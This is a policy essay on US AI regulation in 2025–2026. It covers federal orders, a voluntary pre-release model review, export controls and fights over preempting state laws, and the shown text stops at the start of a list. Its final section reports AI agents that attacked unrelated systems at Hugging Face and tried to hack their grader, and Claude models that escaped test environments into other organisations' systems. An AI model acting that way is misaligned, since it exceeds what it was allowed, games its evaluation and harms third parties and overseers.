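When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government had few rules specifically for AI developers, and the main ones came from Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order contained only two principal categories of regulation for AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Trump revoked the order on his first day. Sixteen months later, he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release.

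### What Biden required and what Trump repealed

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

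A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected its model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it. Biden also wanted cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer rented enough computing power to train a model that could help with cyberattacks.

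None of this gave an official the power to stop a release, even if a company sent the Commerce Department alarming test results. The department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not adopted it when Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later, in his order on AI leadership, Trump told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order.

The repeal ended developers' duty to inform the government. A quarterly report seems unlikely to have reduced American developers' lead by much, though a report also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Voluntary testing continued under the new president. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

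### The Action Plan's deregulation

The July 2025 action plan introduced more than 90 policies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing*. The administration carried out several of the deregulatory ones. In September 2025, the White House science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had instructions to review Biden-era cases that might burden AI. That December, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres on the day the plan came out. His December 2025 order on state regulation took up the plan's proposal to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. *5 Things to Know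 About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes that order as putting the plan into operation.

The plan also directed the budget office to work with agencies to repeal federal rules that hinder AI. The results are harder to trace, partly because few rules applied to model developers. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observed, the United States had few rules to repeal compared with the European Union, or even with China in some respects. Another proposal was to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk management framework. Companies follow that framework voluntarily, so the deletions would not remove any requirement.

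The same plan promised more government testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models for national security risks before deployment. The AI Track's *Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI Join US Government AI Model Testing* describes this as fulfilling a pledge from July 2025. Just Security noted that some AI safety advocates had given qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

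### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington and led the White House to support some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. If Biden's order had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to send its test results to the Commerce Department. After the repeal, developers could choose what to tell officials about new models.

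The administration reportedly considered making reviews mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*). Some officials compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft that reached Trump in May was much milder. Developers of the most capable models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the models to selected partners. Some in industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Press reports made the draft sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE (2026), for example, wrote that developers would submit models "at least 90 days" before release, although 90 days was the maximum.

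The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). He also stressed the jobs that AI was creating and said the order "could have been a blocker" (Quaggin, *Trump's AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*).

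Sacks, who by then had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had lobbied the president against the draft. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which published the leaked text, he reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The first argument weakens the second, because a voluntary order would have added little delay if companies were already letting officials test their models. The third is a better objection, since it concerns what a later official might do with the scheme.

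The industry was also divided. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft, but SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was said to support it. OpenAI had as much reason as any developer to fear delays to its models, but a large company may also welcome a process that smaller rivals find harder to manage.

### How the signed scheme works

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework, meaning a scheme that companies may join with no legal penalty for staying out. It works as follows:

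1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property govern the access.
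4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners. Many accounts, including those of Michigan Public and Quaggin, instead describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners have the model before the public does, so a developer that cooperates fully might wait well over 30 days before selling it to the public, or barely more than 30.

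The scheme is meant to give defenders, such as banks and water utilities, a head start in repairing their systems. The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reports of vulnerabilities and distribute patches. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Sara Ann Brackett found the clearinghouse puzzling because a national vulnerability database already existed and had a historically large backlog.

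Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model would not meet it by being able to help someone make a biological weapon or by resisting shutdown. The signed order also does not specify what should happen if the government finds a serious danger. Before the cancelled ceremony, Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* that the draft would put off that question. The law firm Jones Walker observes that the scheme resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no".

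Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from citing the section as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Matt Petit, another of the Atlantic Council experts, reads the clause more broadly than its wording supports, as prohibiting agencies from imposing these requirements. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under another law.

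### What the leadership argument changed

The signed order is almost identical to the draft that Trump rejected. BGR found two notable differences: the order cuts the number of days from 90 to 30 and routes NIST's role through the Secretary of Commerce. The other edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing and "lost the war". The licensing clause was already in the draft, so Trump did not add it to meet Sacks's objection.

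On paper, the appeal to the American lead shortened a voluntary review by 60 days and delayed the signing by twelve days, though even that effect is uncertain. Some reports blamed the cancellation on chief executives who could not attend, according to Gizmodo, and one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". But the cut closely matches the objection, and the request for 14 days shows that people in industry were bargaining over the review's length.

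Jones Walker calls the cut from 90 days to 30 "a tell". The firm argues that officials would not have given up two-thirds of the window so readily if they had thought it was needed for important safety work, so they must have seen it as harmful to competitiveness. That conclusion is premature, because 30 days might be enough for the work, and no official published an estimate of how long the testing and patching would take. The limited evidence suggests that 30 days is tight. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council notes that the government needed roughly two months after the Mythos announcement to produce a coordinated response.

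A longer window also has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff for a 90-day process, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noted six model releases in a recent three-month period. With 90-day reviews, all six could have been under review at once.

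The episode also suggests that talk of a race does not block all oversight. After sixteen months of removing constraints on AI developers, the administration created the first pre-release testing scheme that Trump himself had ordered. CAISI's earlier agreements with individual companies were not backed by a presidential order and had no NSA threshold.

The kind of danger probably explains much of this. China could exploit flaws in banking or military software, so supporters could present the review as part of staying ahead. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council, for example, praised the order for serving a "dual mandate" of competitiveness and national security. That case would be harder to make for a rule about biased hiring software. A threshold based only on cyber capabilities is what one would expect if the leadership goal limits which risks the government addresses, but one order cannot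 prove that it does.

### Too weak, or a licence in waiting

Several critics wanted Congress to make the reviews compulsory. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported. Hawley welcomed the order but promoted his own bill with Blumenthal, under which the Energy Department would run mandatory evaluations of advanced AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also asked for mandatory review, Roll Call reported. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president had made the same request before the cancelled ceremony. One strong argument for their position is that a developer careless enough to need an outside check is also the most likely to skip a voluntary review and rush its model to market.

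Other critics feared that the reviews would become compulsory without a vote in Congress. Thierer called the order part of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use open-ended schemes like it to influence what models are allowed to say. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw a related danger that officials could pick winners and losers through their choice of trusted partners, but thought the risk worth taking. They also judged, writing between the cancelled ceremony and the signing, that voluntary cooperation was the "ceiling" of the administration's policy on frontier models, but that judgement held for less than three weeks.

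### Restrictions outside the scheme

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The government banned foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model, and the public lost access. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent that time working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

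The White House turned next to OpenAI, asking it in late June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. It had planned a staggered release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit access to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

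The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The request to OpenAI had no evident legal force, but it came two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had little room to refuse. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any statute, court review or published standard. Thierer, who usually argues for lighter regulation than the Center does, told Semafor that the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had.

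"Licensing" may overstate what happened, since a licence is a standing requirement and the restrictions of June 2026 applied to two companies in a single month. But they went much further than Biden's order, which never held back a model. They also delayed leading American products, the harm Trump had cited in May as his reason for not signing. The goal of leadership seems to have limited the rules officials were willing to write more than it limited their actions when a particular model worried them.

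### The framework since August 2026

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but then declined to publish it. Trump's order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the document with a select group of companies on 4 August. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory.

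Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Closed models are those whose weights the developer does not release publicly. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and the developer's own employees would have limited access.

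That last provision could matter more than the review. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and Fortune (2026) noted that earlier proposals for governing AI tended not to address this. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. If companies do that, most of the internal use will happen before the limits apply.

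The framework leaves out open models and doesn't restrict them once they are released. Chinese developers produce some of the strongest open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two of them in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." The burden of the review therefore falls on American companies that cooperate, the same asymmetry Lehane had complained of in state laws. Some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed products that seem to have the government's approval.

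Secrecy may also keep companies from joining the scheme, which depends on their participation. Semafor reported concerns that firms that had not been briefed would know too little about it to opt in. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read them.

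After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, people began calling for companies to report such incidents publicly. The framework also has no process for this, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), whereas the European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

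GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, went through stages much like those in Trump's order. OpenAI delayed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber capabilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. It then gave the model to a limited set of organisations before its paying customers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Axios attributed the delay to OpenAI's own assessment, so the release is not clear evidence that the federal framework works.

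The document was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. A few days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) had criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work for the Defense Department, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the scheme voluntary. Until the government publishes results, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have found any flaws or delayed any models.

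## State AI laws and the push to override them

Congress has passed no general AI law and the federal review is voluntary, so most of the binding rules written specifically for AI developers in the United States are state laws. In 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. States enacted 145 AI-related laws that year, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai reported by S&P Global. After Trump revoked Biden's order, few federal AI rules were left for a president to repeal, so people who thought regulation endangered the American lead had to turn their attention to states such as California, New York and Colorado.

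### What the main state laws require

California's SB 53, which covers frontier models, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

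New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours under the New York law, compared with usually 15 days in California. Illinois legislators built on both laws in 2026. They added a requirement that an independent auditor review whether developers comply with their own policies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

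Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use AI to make decisions about people to assess and manage the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and lending. Industry objected, legislators postponed the act, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, before it had taken effect. From 1 January 2027, according to Addicting Info's summary, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision is adverse, the company must explain within 30 days what part the system played. People can ask for a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until the end of the decade companies get a chance to fix a violation before being penalised.

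California and New York regulate the companies that build the most capable models, so their laws could affect the capability goal. Colorado's law mostly concerns the banks, employers and insurers that use AI, so it matters more for domestic adoption.

### Two attempts in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Cruz led the effort in the Senate and argued that state regulation would impede the market's growth (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This argument was the domestic part of the case he had made that month at his hearing on winning the AI race. His version of the moratorium made some federal broadband funding conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws.

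On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. State attorneys general had objected, more than 260 state legislators had called the measure "reckless", and some Republican governors had complained about child safety and states' rights. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed and even Cruz voted to strike the provision once it was bound to lose. But after two months of talk about China, there was still no majority for removing state rules without replacing them.

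Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea on social media, writing that "China will easily catch us in the AI race" without a single federal standard, and that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" if there is one.

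In his post, Trump treated one statute as deciding the whole AI contest, but he gave no reason to think that the state laws of 2025 were slowing developers enough to decide it. At the time, SB 53 had not taken effect, Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act, and Colorado had postponed its law.

Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the moratorium had nothing to do with defence. It would belong in a defence bill if state laws could deprive the country of a decisive military technology, but that premise is the weak point in the argument for including it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill", and Congress passed the defence bill without it.

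### How Executive Order 14365 works

The administration was already preparing to act alone. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that a draft executive order, leaked on 19 November, would restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December.

The order gives the AI race as the reason for overriding state laws. "To win," Trump wrote, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The text in the Federal Register then lists three objections to state laws: that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that some laws, such as Colorado's, force developers to build ideological bias into their models; and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Only the first objection is directly about speed, and someone could hold the other two without being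 concerned about competition with China.

Because an order cannot void a state law, Trump told officials to use four kinds of pressure.

**Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considers onerous, including any that the task force should challenge.

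States on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. This money is the roughly $21 billion left over after paying for the networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

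The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

**Legislation.** Trump's advisers were to draft a federal framework for Congress. The draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. However, the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

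Each kind of pressure has a legal weakness. Federal regulations can preempt state laws, but Washington had very few for AI developers, and the administration's deregulation made this weakness worse. The argument about interstate commerce has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A judge also cannot strike down a state law because it might help China. The task force has to show that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and many laws that AI companies would dislike do neither.

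The funding condition depends on what Congress allowed when it created the broadband programme. Lawfare reconstructs the administration's theory as being that the statute lets officials consider whether a state's planned use of the money is in the public interest, and that a state's AI policy bears on that. House Energy and Commerce Democrats rejected this in a March 2026 letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme. They argued that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility and that the agency could not limit how states use the money.

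The Supreme Court has also held that conditions on federal grants should be clear and related to the programme's purpose. The order seems designed to meet this requirement, since it requires the funding notice to describe how a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband deployment. The connection is strained, because a rule on how an insurer uses an algorithm, for example, does not make it harder to lay fibre.

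### What has happened in court and with the funds

The Justice Department first targeted Colorado's 2024 act, the only state law that the order names. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. The department's task force was created to further the goal of AI leadership, but its argument in this first case was based on discrimination law. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because developers would have to discriminate by race, sex and religion to prevent unequal outcomes (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026)). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a statement in which Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, complained of "woke DEI ideology".

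Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A few weeks later the legislature replaced the act, dropping many of the challenged provisions. The suit may have led legislators to act sooner, but they had already postponed the act under pressure from industry, so it is hard to say how much the federal government contributed to the change. The dispute over the remaining provisions continued into the autumn.

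In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nudes. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). xAI argued that the law, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, restricts too much speech. A federal judge refused the company a temporary restraining order in July and a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither ruling settles the free speech question, and xAI has appealed.

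Minnesota's ban on fake nudes may well be too broad, but it has no obvious effect on which country builds the most capable model, and it looks like the kind of consumer protection the White House had promised to leave alone.

The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline. Under the proposal, a company could break federal law by steering a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The proposal gives Colorado's revised act as its example. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had by then repealed the discrimination provision that the order had criticized.

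The proposal also concedes that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do. That undercuts the case for preemption, since a company that can obey the state law and tell its users about it faces no conflict between state and federal law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment.

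The funding threat has mostly produced delay. NTIA was due to publish guidance by 11 March on how states could spend the $21 billion and which might be ineligible. It postponed the guidance to review comments and meet state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that in early September the agency directed part of the money to locations that still lacked service, but said more guidance was not coming soon. By the end of the month the Commerce Department had missed several of its own deadlines. Senators of both parties, including Republicans Bill Cassidy and Susan Collins, were asking for answers (Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026)).

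Holding up federal money for every state is a poor way to discourage state AI laws. A threat works if states with onerous laws lose money that other states receive. While all states are waiting for the money, a state gains nothing by repealing its AI law, and states that never passed one have a grievance against the federal government. About 160 state legislators from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the funds, according to Telecompetitor.

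The order did not stop states from legislating either. The Associated Press reported in June that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors. By then, the White House had given no sign of suing a state itself or withholding money from one over an AI law.

### The White House framework and the bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. The order had made it national policy to sustain AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The framework urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. It offered more than the 2025 moratorium, because Congress would replace some state protections as well as remove them. But only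 Congress could enact it, and its members had started writing bills with heavier duties for developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed a California law requiring summaries of training data among those the draft would override. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal versions. The draft does not distinguish "federalized" from preempted.

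The draft federal bill covers developers with revenue above $500 million and defines a catastrophe as death or injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering both internal use and public releases of their models, and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

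Obernolte said the draft would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". Trahan hoped it would let the country "set the global standard". Both sponsors used the leadership goal to support a bill that would impose audits and daily fines, whereas Cruz had warned in 2025 about audits and compliance costs.

Critics mostly attacked the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably passes that test for frontier safety, where the federal duties are at least close to the state ones. It does worse on training data if Congress removes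 California's disclosure rule without enacting an equivalent. Because the preemption would last three years, a state that noticed a new danger in model development in the first year could not act on it until the fourth.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill aimed at the most advanced models. It keeps the independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with lighter duties for smaller developers. Its sponsors say the uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

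Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. These terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

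Cruz was one of the three senators running the talks. In 2025 he wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without adding any federal rules. Sixteen months after his hearing on the AI race, he was negotiating a bill that might let officials stop a release, which neither SB 53 nor Biden's order allowed. If the bill passed in that form, an American developer could face fewer rules but wait longer to release a model.

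House plans from November 2026, after the Democrats' midterm victory, would set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws, so California or New York could demand more. This would meet Carson's objection but deny advocates of preemption most of what they want, because a developer selling nationwide would still have to satisfy the strictest state. Trump, who has asked for a single standard, could veto such a bill.

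### Does the patchwork slow American developers?

All these attempts rely on the claim that many different state laws burden developers enough to affect competition with China. The number of bills is weak evidence for this. Quinlan reported over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but only a fraction became law. Those laws cover topics ranging from election deepfakes to companion chatbots, and most have little to do with training a frontier model.

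Only California, New York and Illinois have so far passed safety laws aimed at frontier AI companies, though Massachusetts legislators were negotiating another in October. The three laws overlap, since Illinois copied elements of the other two. A company can write one safety framework, report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. Complying with all three laws therefore costs much less than three times as much as complying with one. The added expense is mainly for legal work and reporting, which a company with revenue over $500 million can do while its engineers continue training models.

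The June draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones and add heavy fines. Preemption on those terms would save developers little more than the expense of complying with different state rules. Supporters who say this saving decides the AI race have to explain how differences in reporting deadlines and audits could delay the country by months.

Start-ups have a better case against state laws on how AI is used and deployed. A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states may have to learn 30 sets of rules on notices, appeals and bias without a legal department. Such costs could slow the spread of AI through the economy. Yet the June draft would leave these laws in place and remove a smaller patchwork that hurts start-ups less.

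The argument against state AI laws is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current laws. States are still adding laws, and two laws with incompatible requirements would do more damage than ten with the same requirement. A single large state could also require approval before release, which would delay a model nationwide if the developer did not want to release it in the other states first. House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy made a related point when they called New York a "de facto national regulator" under the RAISE Act. Their objection has force even if the law costs developers nothing, because people in Ohio do not elect New York's legislature. It is a reason for Congress to write a national standard, but it gives little guidance on how strict that standard should be.

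State officials of both parties have mostly replied that somebody has to act while Congress does not. In 2026, Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed laws on chatbots, as did Democratic-led Connecticut and Oregon. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

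States also weigh the cost to industry without instructions from Washington. The Associated Press found that legislators had retreated from earlier, broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them as too onerous. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before Trump's order, and Colorado postponed its own act before the Justice Department went to court.

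## The 2026 calls to slow down and the government's answer

Opponents of AI regulation, in Congress and in the fight over state laws, have relied heavily on the argument that it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead of China. In September 2026, the heads of several of those companies asked for a slower pace. If the government was holding back from regulation mainly to avoid handicapping the companies, their request gave it a reason to reconsider, or at least to explain why they were wrong about what staying ahead required.

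### The incidents behind the request

The request followed a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" because agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed.

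Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is one executive's judgement, but other companies had also lost control of models during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

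Amodei's other reason was that AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already put the subject in the news a few days before the essay appeared. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Coxon said the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives". Coxon wanted international rules as well as self-regulation. He hoped that Chinese developers, who were trying to build the same technology, would see the same problems and agree to slow down too.

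### What each executive supported

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that the industry had to make its models more capable at a slower rate, and he called this "pacing". It does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

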